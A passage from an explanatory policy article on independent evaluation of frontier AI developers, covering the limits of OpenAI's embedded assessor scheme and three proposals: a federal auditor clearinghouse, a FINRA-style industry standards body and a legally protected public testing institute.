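Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's, and critics agree. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they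 can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list.

Mowshowitz also concludes that the scheme falls short of Altman's promise, but welcomes it because OpenAI acted voluntarily and the four are credible. Of the four, Goodfire has the weakest claim to independence. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work, and notes a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down, which counts in its favor, but it is still awkward for a company to make an independent assessment of a possible buyer.

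Anthropic's arrangement looks better than OpenAI's on access. But METR had broad access and its report still left out most of its best evidence, so the value of these schemes depends on what evaluators can publish as well as what they can see.

### Proposed remedies

Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Three other proposals would change who controls evaluation.

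*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a September memo from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes that AI companies no longer choose their own auditors. Companies would voluntarily pay an industry fee, and a federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, oversee them and assign them to audits. Auditors would then not need to please a developer to get their next job. According to the memo, AI safety claims now rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by evaluators they have chosen. This overlooks AISI and the US centre, but it is true of the new embedded schemes.

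The main objection is that careless developers could stay out to save the fee and avoid the audit, while careful ones might pay to prove that their models are safe. Congress could make participation compulsory, which would turn the scheme into regulation. The memo also argues that recent Supreme Court decisions and partisan influence have made federal agencies less able to do neutral technical work. A federal clearinghouse would face some of the same pressure, though politicians would probably find it harder to influence a dozen private auditors than one office.

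Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed FINRA as the model for an independent standards body for frontier AI. American brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA and pay its fees. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine or expel them. A federal regulator supervises it. An AI body built the same way could make access for evaluators a condition of membership, which METR and AISI can't do. It could also pay its staff more than a government does and adapt its tests quickly.

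Such a body would depend on money from the industry it oversees. FINRA has the same problem, but it has roughly 3,000 member firms, so no single broker matters much to its budget. Only a few companies build frontier models. If six of them paid equal fees, each would supply about 17% of the money, and one unhappy member could seriously harm the body. The companies might also write standards that suit themselves and are expensive for newcomers to meet. A strong public regulator above the body would reduce both dangers, but governments would then still need their own expert testers.

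A third option is to keep testing in a public institute and protect that institute by law. The head would serve a fixed term, and ministers could dismiss them early only for a reason such as misconduct. The institute would have to publish its findings within a set time, leaving out dangerous details and real trade secrets. The arm's-length body that Peter Kyle promised in 2024 would have been a step towards this.

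If AISI had a duty to publish its reports, developers that now show it unreleased models in confidence might stop, and no British law would oblige them to continue. Parliament would therefore have to combine the duty with a right to test models. In the United States, a fixed term might not protect the centre's head from dismissal by the president. One of the rulings the memo cites, *Slaughter*, concerned a president's power to dismiss a member of an independent commission. Congress could still require the centre to publish, since that duty would bind whoever was in charge.
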